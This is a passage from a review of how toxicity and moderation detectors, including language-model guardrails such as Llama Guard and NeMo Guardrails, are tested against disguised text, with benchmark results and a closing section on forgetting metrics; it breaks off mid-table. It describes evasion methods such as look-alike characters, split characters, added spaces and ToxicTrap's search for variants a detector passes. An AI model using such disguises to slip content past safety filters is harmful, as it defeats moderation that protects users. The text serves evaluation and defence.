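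With Chinese instructions, GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emoji. With English instructions, it fell from 0.764 to 0.709 with sound-alikes and 0.621 with emoji. Emoji therefore lowered the score by 0.04 or 0.14, depending only on the language of the instructions. Three smaller language models, which the researchers had fine-tuned on another Chinese dataset, lost between 0.02 and 0.06 with Chinese instructions.

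The paper also reports that sound-alikes lowered the macro F1 of a simple word list from 0.300 to 0.003. The lower figure can't be macro F1, because a list that no longer matched anything would label every sentence harmless and score about 0.33 on a set that is half toxic and half harmless.

The program chose words to disguise from its dictionaries, whether or not they were offensive, so some disguised sentences still contain an undisguised insult. Xiao and colleagues recommend that later researchers collect disguised text from real forums. PCR-ToxiCN, a later dataset, contains sound-alikes collected this way and is one of the three sources of SinoGlyphBench.

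For SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the insults, threats, names of targeted groups and other words that decide each text's label. A program then made three versions of each text, changing only the marked words, only the context, or both. It did this twice, once by splitting characters into parts and once by using look-alike parts from other scripts. The benchmark has 980 texts, including a stricter set of 157 with equal numbers of changeable characters in the marked words and the context.

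Each model judged the original and disguised versions using the same prompt. Comparing versions of the same text limits the effect of disputed labels. This matters because two annotators initially agreed only modestly on the four labels, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Across 12 models, changing only the context turned 18.4% of the decisions that had been correct on the original text into errors. The figure was 22.7% for changes to the key words and 31.7% for changes to both. Hiding the insult does more damage, but models lost almost a fifth of their correct decisions even when every key word was intact, so much of the problem comes from unusual writing in general.

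Models lost about a quarter of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points overall because some wrong decisions became right. The published figures imply that about 12 of every 100 decisions went from right to wrong and about 7 went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run.

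#### Text or image?

Wang and colleagues also showed the texts to ten of the models as images. On the stricter set, when characters were split, models kept 83.6% of their correct decisions with text and 78.1% with images. When the parts came from another script, they kept 76.2% with text and 80.7% with images. A likely reason is that a model reading text receives different computer codes for the Japanese カ and the Chinese 力, while the two look nearly identical in an image. Reading posts as images would therefore help with some disguises and hurt with others.

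Models differed far more on disguised text than on clean text. The table shows results for the stricter set under the plain prompt, where both key words and context were changed, averaged over the two kinds of disguise.

| Model | Accuracy on original text | Correct decisions kept, text | Correct decisions kept, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 90% | 89% |
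| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69% | 83% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 75% | 74% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 57% | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 73% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 61% | 68% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate on the original texts but lost a quarter of its correct decisions when they were disguised, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost about 5%. An operator could therefore learn almost nothing about a model's resistance to these disguises from its accuracy on the original texts. But each model made only about 100 correct decisions on the originals, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little. Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped by only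 1.0 to 1.5 points on average.

Two annotators correctly identified 99% of the altered characters when shown each one on its own. This check doesn't measure how easily people can read a whole sentence in which most characters are altered.

### Undoing a disguise before classification

An operator can also repair the detector's input without changing the detector. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested this with a Polish detector that has separate labels for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A repair program first turned Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters, closed up spaced-out words, shortened repeated letters and changed digits back into letters. It did not change web addresses, email addresses or numbers.

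The test used six attacks on 520 harmful prompts. Macro F1, the average F1 over the five categories, was 0.496 on the clean prompts. The flip rate is the share of category decisions that changed when the prompt was disguised.

| Attack | Also used in training? | Macro F1, unrepaired | Macro F1, repaired | Flip rate, unrepaired | Flip rate, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Yes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
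| Digits for letters | Yes | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | No | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | No | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing marks | Yes | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | No | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The detector makes five decisions per prompt, so a flip rate of 8.7% means an average of about 0.4 changed decisions per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one change is probably well above 8.7%.

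The repair program didn't restore missing marks, because removing them loses information. Without its mark, "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard), and a program would have to guess from context which the writer meant. The detector still worked well on text with missing marks, perhaps because its training data included such text. Of the five single attacks, added spaces and repeated letters did the most damage. Neither was in the training data, which may be why, but they may also just change the text more.

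Górski and colleagues call their measurement "a partly closed loop". Their program reverses transformations they had applied themselves, so it was almost bound to work. The measurement shows that the program handles known disguises, but not that it would stop someone trying to get around it. The human-written English spellings that Le and colleagues collected often got past similar cleaning.

The Polish test set also can't be used to check whether repairing harmless text makes the detector flag it, because all 520 prompts are harmful. The crime category applies to 97% of the prompts and vulgarity to very few, yet both count equally in macro F1. The Polish version of HateCheck would make a fairer test because it includes harmless sentences and other people wrote it. Without repair, the detector caught only 41% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck when spaces were added to them.

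Górski and colleagues also rejected PL-Guard, a public Polish test set, because 899 of its 900 texts were in their detector's training data. The detector's performance did not drop under attack on this set, probably because it had memorised the answers.

A disguise is harder to undo when it has several possible originals. Xiao and colleagues tried replacing Chinese characters with pinyin, the standard spelling of their sounds in Latin letters. Characters that sound the same usually have the same pinyin, so this should cancel a disguise that swaps one for another. The three fine-tuned models did score the same on original and disguised sentences once both were in pinyin. But with Chinese instructions they scored only 0.61 to 0.63 on the pinyin, worse than the 0.67 they had reached on the disguised characters. Converting to pinyin removed the disguise, but it also removed the differences between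 words that sound alike.

Lee and colleagues used language models to restore disguised Korean sentences. Their fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored 36 on chrF, while people scored 82. Disguised characters remained in only 1% of its outputs, because the model wrote fluent standard Korean and made up whatever it couldn't recover. If a platform repaired text this way, its detector might judge a sentence that the user never wrote. Added symbols were the easiest change to undo, and texts containing them had the highest error ratio in classification, so deleting symbols may be worthwhile.

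Even if models restored every disguised text perfectly, they would still mislabel many of them. In SinoGlyphBench, the models had to transcribe each disguised text, restore the intended message and then label it. In 33% of cases, they did the first two steps well enough but still chose the wrong label. They also mislabelled about half of the undisguised texts, so many of these errors probably had nothing to do with the disguise.

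### No sequence and no dates

All four tests are static benchmarks. KOTOX's three levels reflect the number of rules applied to a text, not successive updates to the detector. A researcher could make KOTOX a sequential test by training a detector on one category at a time and retesting it on the earlier ones, since the program can apply each rule separately.

A time-ordered evaluation would need new data. Programs created most of the disguises in these tests, so even the date of the original post would not show when people started using a particular disguise.

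## When does a score on disguised text mislead?

Researchers usually report the effect of a disguise as one number, such as the drop in accuracy or the share of attacks that succeed. That number depends on how they calculate it, which texts they include and, for a commercial service, when they run the test.

### Measures of resilience

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts, first unaltered and then with the same kinds of alteration applied to both groups.

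| | Clean | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts flagged, of 1,000 | 900 | 630 |
| Harmless texts flagged, of 1,000 | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 74.0% |

The **absolute drop** is the clean score minus the disguised score, here 18.5 percentage points. The **relative drop** is that difference divided by the clean score, here 18.5 / 92.5 = 20%.

A relative drop of 20% in accuracy understates the damage, because guessing would get half the labels right. The detector was 42.5 percentage points better than guessing on clean text but is only 24 points better on disguised text, so it has lost 44% of its advantage over guessing. Even a disguise that reduced the detector to guessing would cause a relative drop of only 46%.

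**Attack success rate** is normally the share of previously caught toxic texts that a detector misses once they are disguised. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 toxic texts when they are clean. When all 1,000 are disguised, it catches 630 of those 900 and none of the other 100. The attack success rate is then 270 / 900 = 30%. Some researchers instead divide all misses by all toxic texts, which gives 370 / 1,000 = 37%. That figure includes the 100 texts that the detector missed even without a disguise.

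The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) presents ToxicTrap, a family of attacks that alter a toxic text until the target detector labels it harmless. Against a BERT model trained on tweets, the standard search succeeded on 72% of texts and sent the detector an average of 48 versions of each. A more thorough search succeeded on 90% but sent an average of 442 versions of each.

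A low attack success rate can also hide a weak detector. If a detector catches only 500 of the 1,000 clean toxic texts, and still catches 450 of those 500 once they are disguised, its attack success rate is 10%. The first detector's rate is 30%, but it misses 370 disguised texts, while this one misses 550. Something like this may have happened when Bespalov and colleagues retrained their tweet model on the output of five other attacks. ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72% to 6%, but the model's recall on ordinary tweets, averaged over its three classes, also fell, from 0.71 to 0.64.

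**Flip rate** is the share of all decisions, on toxic and harmless texts alike, that change when the texts are disguised. In the example it is at least 370 / 2,000 = 18.5%, and higher if some wrong decisions became right. Suppose that, after disguise, the detector caught 20 toxic texts it had missed and stopped flagging 10 harmless ones. With the same totals, accuracy would still be 74.0%, but the flip rate would be 21.5%. Flip rate doesn't require correct labels, which helps when people disagree about them. However, a program that called everything harmless would have a perfect flip rate of zero.

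**Worst-type accuracy** is the accuracy on whichever perturbation type the detector handles worst. If the 2,000 disguised texts contain five types in equal numbers, the average of 74% could come from accuracies of 86%, 84%, 80%, 70% and 50%. The detector is only guessing on the last type, and users who discover that type will keep using it. But the lowest score is partly due to chance. If the detector's true accuracy were 74% on each of nine types, and each type had 50 texts, the worst type would typically score about 65%. The measure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the number of texts per type.

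### When most comments are harmless

Half the texts in the example are toxic, but on most platforms the share is far lower. Suppose it is 2%. If *r* is recall, *f* is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags and *p* is the share of comments that are toxic, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Out of 10,000 unaltered comments, the detector correctly flags 180 of the 200 toxic ones and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its precision is 180 / 670, or 27%. If all the comments are altered, it flags 126 toxic ones and 1,470 harmless ones, so precision falls to 8%. Moderators then have more than twice as many flagged comments to read and find fewer toxic ones among them. On the balanced test, precision fell only from 95% to 81%.

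The 8% precision is a worst case because it assumes that everyone alters their spelling. If only the toxic commenters did, precision would be about 20%. To estimate the actual precision, an operator needs to know what share of harmless comments contain unusual spelling and what share of all comments are toxic. Both shares can change over the years.

The same arithmetic applies to the detector's scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on that set, it would mean about an 8% chance on a platform where 2% of comments are toxic, assuming the comments were otherwise similar.

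Testing on a random sample of real posts would avoid this problem, but such a sample contains very little disguised abuse. *HateDay* (2024) uses this approach for hate speech, with 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. If 2% of 20,000 tweets were toxic and one in twenty of those was disguised, there would be only 20 disguised toxic tweets. It is more practical to measure recall and false alarms on a purpose-built set, then use a random sample to estimate how common toxic text is.

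### When the alteration removes the insult

ToxicTrap can change individual characters or replace whole words with related ones. To preserve the meaning, Bespalov and colleagues required a replacement to be the same part of speech, and a separate model had to rate the new sentence as similar to the old one. They also limited changes to 10% of the words, but the average share changed in tweets was about 19%, perhaps because one word is more than a tenth of a short tweet.

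None of these rules requires the sentence to still be insulting. In one example, the program replaced an insult with "child". The detector classified the result as harmless, which was arguably correct, but the attack counted as a success.

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) measured how common such failures are. They gathered 25 attack recipes, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap and five adapted from attacks on general text classifiers. Starting from toxic Wikipedia comments and offensive tweets, they ran the recipes against three detectors they had trained. This produced 936,742 altered texts, two thirds of them from ToxicTrap.

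Some of these were good disguises, such as changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead". Others reversed the meaning, as when "incompetent idiots running Seattle" became "capable geeks running Seattle". The similarity rules allowed this swap because "incompetent" and "capable" are both adjectives and the sentences have the same structure.

Zhu and colleagues put the texts through four automatic filters. The first removed duplicates and the second removed texts with bad grammar. The third was a BERT model they had trained to recognise natural-sounding text. The fourth kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic. After each step, people checked a sample of 200 texts.

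| Step | Texts left | Share of original | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | 100% | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates | 475,248 | 50.7% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar | 425,048 | 45.4% | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness | 401,782 | 42.9% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity | 264,672 | 28.3% | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The filters removed almost three quarters of the texts, but most of those were duplicates. Before filtering, about 11% of the texts were not toxic, so a perfect detector would have appeared to miss 11%. After filtering, it would still appear to miss about 6%, though with samples of 200 the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

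In the paper's best result, NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language model applications, missed 9% of the disguised Wikipedia comments and 7% of the disguised tweets when it ran on GPT-3.5. Many of the texts it missed may no longer have been toxic.

#### What the filters threw away

The toxicity filter also discarded many good examples. Judging by the human checks, about 104,000 of the 137,110 texts it removed, or roughly three quarters, were probably toxic. One of the filter's two models was a small language model with an accuracy of only 76%.

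The discarded texts were disguised insults that at least one of two other toxicity models failed to recognise, so they probably included many of the most effective disguises. TaeBench may therefore be easier than the attacks it came from.

The naturalness filter raises a similar problem. The people who labelled its training data were told to consider whether someone had replaced characters on purpose to hide the meaning. By that standard, "id10t" could count as unnatural, even though people do write it. The filter is reasonable for finding plausible English sentences, but counterproductive for a benchmark of deliberate disguise.

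Filtering also made little difference when Zhu and colleagues used the texts for training. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary comments plus either filtered or unfiltered disguised texts, in equal amounts. It then missed 15% of the disguised test texts with the filtered data and 17% with the unfiltered. Detoxify missed 23% either way. They filtered the test texts in all cases, so these results show how much filtering improves training data, not how much it changes a benchmark score.

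The retrained detectors are described as more resilient to unseen attacks, but the training and test texts came from the same 25 attack recipes. So the results are better evidence that a detector can learn to resist known attacks.

### When the examples are chosen because they fooled a detector

A test set made only of attacks that fooled one detector overstates that detector's weakness and biases comparisons with other detectors against it.

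Suppose two detectors each miss 300 of 1,000 disguised texts, and 150 of those misses are the same texts. If a researcher builds a benchmark from the first detector's 300 misses, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%, so the second looks much better even though they are equally good. The first would also appear to improve if it were retrained from a different random starting point, because it would then miss some different texts.

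TaeBench shows signs of this. Two of the three detectors that Zhu and colleagues attacked were DistilBERT models trained on Wikipedia comments. In a later test, a DistilBERT model trained on the same comments, with no disguised examples, missed 75% of the disguised comments, while Detoxify, trained on the same data, missed 54%. Architecture may explain part of the gap, but DistilBERT also flagged 56% of the altered harmless comments, which the researchers had selected in the same way. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts, was 34%. This is worse than guessing and hard to explain except by the selection.

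Research on other language tasks suggests that the problem is general. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to make four datasets harder. Two of the datasets were about whether one sentence follows from another, and two had multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each model, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts, removed the texts that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process on the rest.

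Filtering datasets to make them harder lowered every model's score, as intended, but it also changed the ranking of the models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models did especially badly on data filtered with the same underlying model. Phang and colleagues note that some of the changes in ranking may be noise, because the scores after filtering were so close that a few answers could reorder them. They don't conclude that researchers should stop building such tests.

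They also found that filtering left a disproportionate number of texts whose labels people disagreed about. A similar effect is likely with toxicity, because a program searching for a way to get a harmless label can either disguise the insult or remove it, and removing it may well be easier. Selecting texts that fooled a detector would then also select texts still labelled toxic after the insult is gone.

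Scores on DynEscape could be biased because its texts had already got past a detector. Researchers who use an attack to build a test can reduce this bias by publishing the failed attempts too.

### When only the toxic text is disguised

Many tests disguise only the toxic texts. In the invented example, the detector would then still have raised 50 false alarms, and its accuracy on the disguised set would have been 79% instead of 74%. The test would miss the 100 extra harmless texts that the detector flags when they are written in unusual ways.

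The problem gets worse if the training data has the same imbalance, because a detector can then learn to treat odd spelling as abuse. KOTOX avoids this by including disguised neutral sentences.

Choosing which words to alter can cause a milder version of the problem. Kurita and colleagues trained a simple classifier on public comments to find the 50,000 words and other text fragments most strongly associated with toxicity, then used this list to decide what to alter. The method is realistic because it needs no access to the detector's scores. But toxic comments contain more of the listed words than harmless ones, so they would also tend to contain more alterations.

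Zhu and colleagues tested the effect by making a second set, TaeBench+, which adds harmless texts that an attack had altered until a detector flagged them. The filters kept only 4% of these altered texts. The table shows how DistilBERT performed on Wikipedia comments after training with different additions to its ordinary data.

| Added training data | Macro F1, ordinary comments | Disguised toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
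|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 75% | 56% |
| Unfiltered disguised toxic texts | 79.2% | 17% | 76% |
| TaeBench | 80.4% | 15% | 75% |
| TaeBench+ | 81.9% | 13% | 66% |
| TaeBench+, with harmless examples repeated for balance | 82.0% | 16% | 53% |

Training on TaeBench reduced misses from 75% to 15% but increased false alarms on altered harmless texts from 56% to 75%. The score on ordinary comments barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that score and the attack success rate would have missed the increase in false alarms. Adding altered harmless texts to the training data reduced false alarms to 53%, slightly below the original rate.

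The paper also reports a much better result for Detoxify, whose false alarm rate fell to 4% with the balanced data. But Detoxify's false alarm rates in that comparison are all multiples of 1/126, and several are impossible with the 1,575 altered harmless Wikipedia comments that the researchers say they used. There were 126 altered harmless tweets, so the figures probably come from those. The ready-made version of Detoxify flagged 81% of the altered harmless Wikipedia comments.

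The ranking of ready-made detectors also depends on whether false alarms count.

| Detector | Clean toxic comments missed | Disguised toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged | Balanced accuracy on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | Not reported | 9% | 60% | 65% |
| OpenAI moderation (text-moderation-007) | 24% | 22% | 33% | 72% |
| Detoxify | 9% | 36% | 81% | 41% |
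| Llama Guard | 44% | 77% | 3% | 60% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest disguised comments but flagged most of the harmless ones. Llama Guard did the opposite. It also missed 44% of the toxic comments when they weren't disguised, perhaps because its policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. Zhu and colleagues call the miss rate on disguised text an attack success rate, but much of Llama Guard's 77% comes from comments it would have missed without the disguise.

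OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer disguised comments than clean ones, but this doesn't show that disguise made toxicity easier to detect. The disguised set contains only comments that the researchers' own detectors had originally caught and that both filter models judged toxic, so it may have left out many borderline cases.

The false alarm rates are also higher than operators should expect from everyday typos and slang, because the harmless texts were chosen from those that a detector trained on Wikipedia comments had wrongly flagged as toxic. This selection probably raises the false alarm rate most for Detoxify, which was trained on related data.

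### When a commercial service changes between tests

Companies can change their commercial detectors without notice, so tests run on different dates may not evaluate the same detector. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these changes by sending old texts to Perspective again.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers split into openings and continuations to test whether language models would continue the openings in a toxic way. The set originally had 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. When they rescored the sentences in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter, and the bottom quarter had grown to 48,600. The number of openings that scored above 0.5 had fallen from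 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. The openings are the prompts whose changed labels Hartmann and colleagues report.

Many of the changes were corrections. The score for the opening "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The service had improved, but researchers still could not reliably compare new scores with old ones.

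Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored text from the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM had scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. Although HELM had been running for only about six months, rescoring changed the share of output rated toxic for 13 models and moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

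The differences in HELM were often small, and the least toxic models mostly kept their rankings. Changes were larger for UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its creators had compared it with older methods using those methods' published scores. When UDDIA was rescored within months of publication, its toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the paper's measure of worst-case output. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop.

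None of these experiments used deliberately disguised text, but the risk is the same. If a researcher takes a detector's clean score from an old paper and measures the disguised score today, the difference includes the effects of any changes to the service in between. An update could make a disguise look harmless, or introduce errors that seem to come from the disguise. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the clean and disguised versions on the same day and publishing the date. For benchmarks that keep adding results, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of control texts each time. If those scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too.

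Researchers can rescore text with Perspective only while the service exists, and as of October 2026 it is in its last three months. Jigsaw said it would accept requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026, so researchers who don't already have access can't repeat earlier tests.

Some of the versions that TaeBench tested are also being shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists text-moderation-007 as shut down on 27 October 2025, and GPT-3.5, which NeMo Guardrails used in the test, is due to be shut down on 23 October 2026. The replacement moderation model has a dated version, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, so researchers can at least report exactly which version they tested. Detoxify and Llama Guard are easier to test again because anyone can keep a copy.

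Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. After December, researchers will be able to look up how Perspective scored one of those texts, but not how it would have scored a new disguised version.

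## How is forgetting measured when a detector is updated repeatedly?

Researchers measure forgetting by testing the detector on every perturbation type after every update and recording the results in an accuracy matrix, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on type *j* after training stage *i*.

In an invented example, a detector first trains only on clean comments, then on perturbation types A, B and C, one per stage. Half the texts in each test set are toxic, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

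| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 (training on A) | 84% | 62% | 52% |
| After stage 2 (training on B) | 88% | 90% | 55% |
| After stage 3 (training on C) | 70% | 79% | 85% |

The diagonal (84, 90 and 85) shows the detector's accuracy on each type right after training on it. Scores below the diagonal are for types from earlier stages, and scores above it are for types the detector has not trained on yet. Before stage 1, the detector scored 57% on B and 50% on C.

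### Transfer and forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined three measures that summarise the matrix. With T stages, and b(j) for the accuracy on type *j* before any of the training, they are:

final average accuracy = (1 / T) × Σ R(T, j), for j = 1 to T

backward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], for j = 2 to T

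In the example, the final average is (70 + 79 + 85) / 3 = 78.0%. Backward transfer is [(70 − 84) + (79 − 90)] / 2 = −12.5 points, so the detector lost an average of 12.5 points on A and B after learning them. Forward transfer is [(62 − 57) + (55 − 50)] / 2 = +5 points, so training on earlier types helped slightly with the next one.

Even with positive forward transfer, the detector's average accuracy on the next type of disguise was only 58.5%, not far above guessing. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which tests image recognition on photographs in date order, reports this kind of figure separately as next-domain accuracy.

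Forward transfer also depends on the baseline. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a network with random weights, which would score about 50% on both B and C. Forward transfer would then be +8.5, because it would include what the detector had already learned from clean text before training on disguises. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) allows either an untrained model or another reference model as the baseline. An operator would learn more from a comparison with the detector already in service.

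Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure loss from the best earlier score instead of the score straight after training:

forgetting = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [max R(i, j) − R(T, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

where the maximum is over all stages *i* before the last. In the example, forgetting is [(88 − 70) + (90 − 79)] / 2 = 14.5 points, two more than the backward loss. The difference comes entirely from A, which peaked at stage 2, when training on B happened to raise its score from 84% to 88%. Backward transfer compares the final 70% with 84%, and forgetting compares it with 88%. As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out, a type's best score can't be lower than its score straight after training, so forgetting is always at least as large as the backward loss.

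Chaudhry and colleagues argue that backward transfer is incomplete because it ignores every score between the first and the last. An operator would probably agree, because if version 2 of the detector caught A with 88% accuracy, installing version 3 lowered that accuracy by 18 points, whatever version 1 had scored.

But using the best score can overstate forgetting when there are many stages. Suppose the accuracy on a type varies randomly around a constant level, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of eight scores will on average be about 1.4 points above that level, so the measure will show forgetting where there was none. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias.

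#### The same names for different formulas

Later researchers have changed these formulas but often kept the names. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) cite Chaudhry and colleagues for forgetting but measure it from the score immediately after training. *FreeMOCA* (2026), which tests malware classifiers, averages the change at every later stage instead of using only the last. *The CLEAR Benchmark* averages the later scores without subtracting anything. The values below all come from the same invented matrix.

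| Source | Name of the measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Backward transfer | Final score minus score straight after training | −12.5 |
| De Lange and colleagues | Forgetting | Score straight after training minus final score | 12.5 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Forgetting | Best earlier score minus final score | 14.5 |
| *FreeMOCA* | Backward transfer | Every later score minus score straight after training | −7.0 |
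| *The CLEAR Benchmark* | Backward transfer | Every later score | 79.0 |

The formulas also differ when a detector improves on old types. Chaudhry and colleagues leave the final stage out of the maximum, so forgetting is negative for a type whose final score is higher than all its earlier ones. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the final stage, so forgetting can't fall below zero. If a detector gains 10 points on one old type and loses 10 on another, average forgetting is 0 by the first formula and 5 by the second.

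Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the whole matrix. It is small, even with nine types, and anyone can calculate their preferred measure from it.

### What an average over the types seen so far hides

In their main comparison of methods, Kang and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the types the detector has trained on so far. In the invented example, this average is 84% after stage 1, 89% after stage 2 and 78% after stage 3. The drop after stage 3 could have at least two causes, as a comparison with another invented detector shows.

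| After stage 3 | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 70% | 79% | 85% | 78% |
| Other detector | 88% | 90% | 56% | 78% |

If the other detector had the same scores after stage 2, it has forgotten nothing. It has also learned almost nothing about C, on which it scored 55% before stage 3. The two detectors have identical averages, but an operator would need a different remedy for each.

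The average can also rise while a detector forgets. If C were easy, a detector might finish with 86% on A, 88% on B and 96% on C. Its average would rise from 89% to 90%, although it lost two points on each of the older types. The average after stage 3 covers the first three types, so changing the order of the types changes what it measures.

### Joint training and sequential fine-tuning as references

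The matrix alone doesn't explain why the other detector scored only 56% on C. The type may be difficult for any detector of this kind, or the method may prevent the detector from learning new types. Chaudhry and colleagues distinguish these explanations with a measure called intransigence. They train a reference model on the data from all stages up to stage *k* together, which is joint training, and test it on the newest type:

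intransigence at stage k = J(k) − R(k, k)

where J(k) is the reference model's accuracy on type *k*. If joint training reaches 87% on C, intransigence is 2 points for the original detector and 31 for the other one, so the other detector's training method is at fault. If joint training reaches only 58%, the other detector's intransigence is 2 points and C is simply hard.

Intransigence matters because a method can easily avoid forgetting by not learning much. Many methods limit how far training can change the parts of the network used to detect earlier types. Chaudhry and colleagues note that a strict limit reduces forgetting but increases intransigence, and a loose one does the opposite.

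The other usual reference is sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each stage in turn and does nothing to prevent forgetting. Comparing a more elaborate method with it shows how much that method gains. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested both references and their own method, GEM, on 20 tasks using images of handwritten digits, where the digits were rotated by a different angle in each task. GEM stores examples from earlier tasks and adjusts any update that would increase the errors on them.

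| Method | Final average, one pass through the data | Backward transfer, one pass | Final average, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 83% | Not applicable | 89% | Not applicable |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 53% | −8 | 43% | −40 |
| Separate small network for each task | 56% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| GEM | 86% | +5 | 89% | −2 |

Presenting the tasks in order instead of shuffling them together lowered the score by 30 points with one pass and by 46 with five. The drop was larger with five passes because the network fitted each new task more closely and forgot more of the old ones. The separate networks forgot nothing because later training did not change them, but their final average was still far below that of joint training. A backward transfer of zero therefore indicates a good detector only if the final average is also high.

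Joint training and sequential fine-tuning are not strict bounds on performance, although researchers often treat them as the upper and lower limits. GEM did better than joint training after one pass. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, several methods designed to prevent forgetting ended below sequential fine-tuning, and their own method, ContiGuard, ended slightly above joint training. But ContiGuard also receives a language model's notes on what each disguised text may mean. The jointly trained detector does not, so giving it the same notes would make the comparison fairer.

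*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* adds a model trained on a single task. For a toxicity detector, this would show how well the network can learn one perturbation type when it doesn't have to handle others. If the single-type detector did much better on C than the joint one, that would mean learning the types together lowers performance on C, even without forgetting.

### Forgetting in hate speech studies

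Senarath and Purohit (2025) are among the few who report forgetting for hate speech detectors, in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*. They split each of three English datasets into five stages by the group each comment is about, such as religion or gender. They fine-tuned BERT on the stages in turn and measured forgetting relative to the best earlier score, for both accuracy and AUC.

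They compared sequential fine-tuning with replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. All the replay methods kept 500 examples. Their own version also made altered copies of the examples by replacing words with related ones from Wiktionary.

| Dataset | Sequential fine-tuning, accuracy | Sequential fine-tuning, AUC | Random replay, accuracy | Random replay, AUC | Replay with altered copies, accuracy | Replay with altered copies, AUC |
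|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 77.3 | 32.9 | 17.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| HateXplain | 46.1 | 3.0 | 30.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Kennedy and colleagues' dataset | 49.4 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 4.6 |

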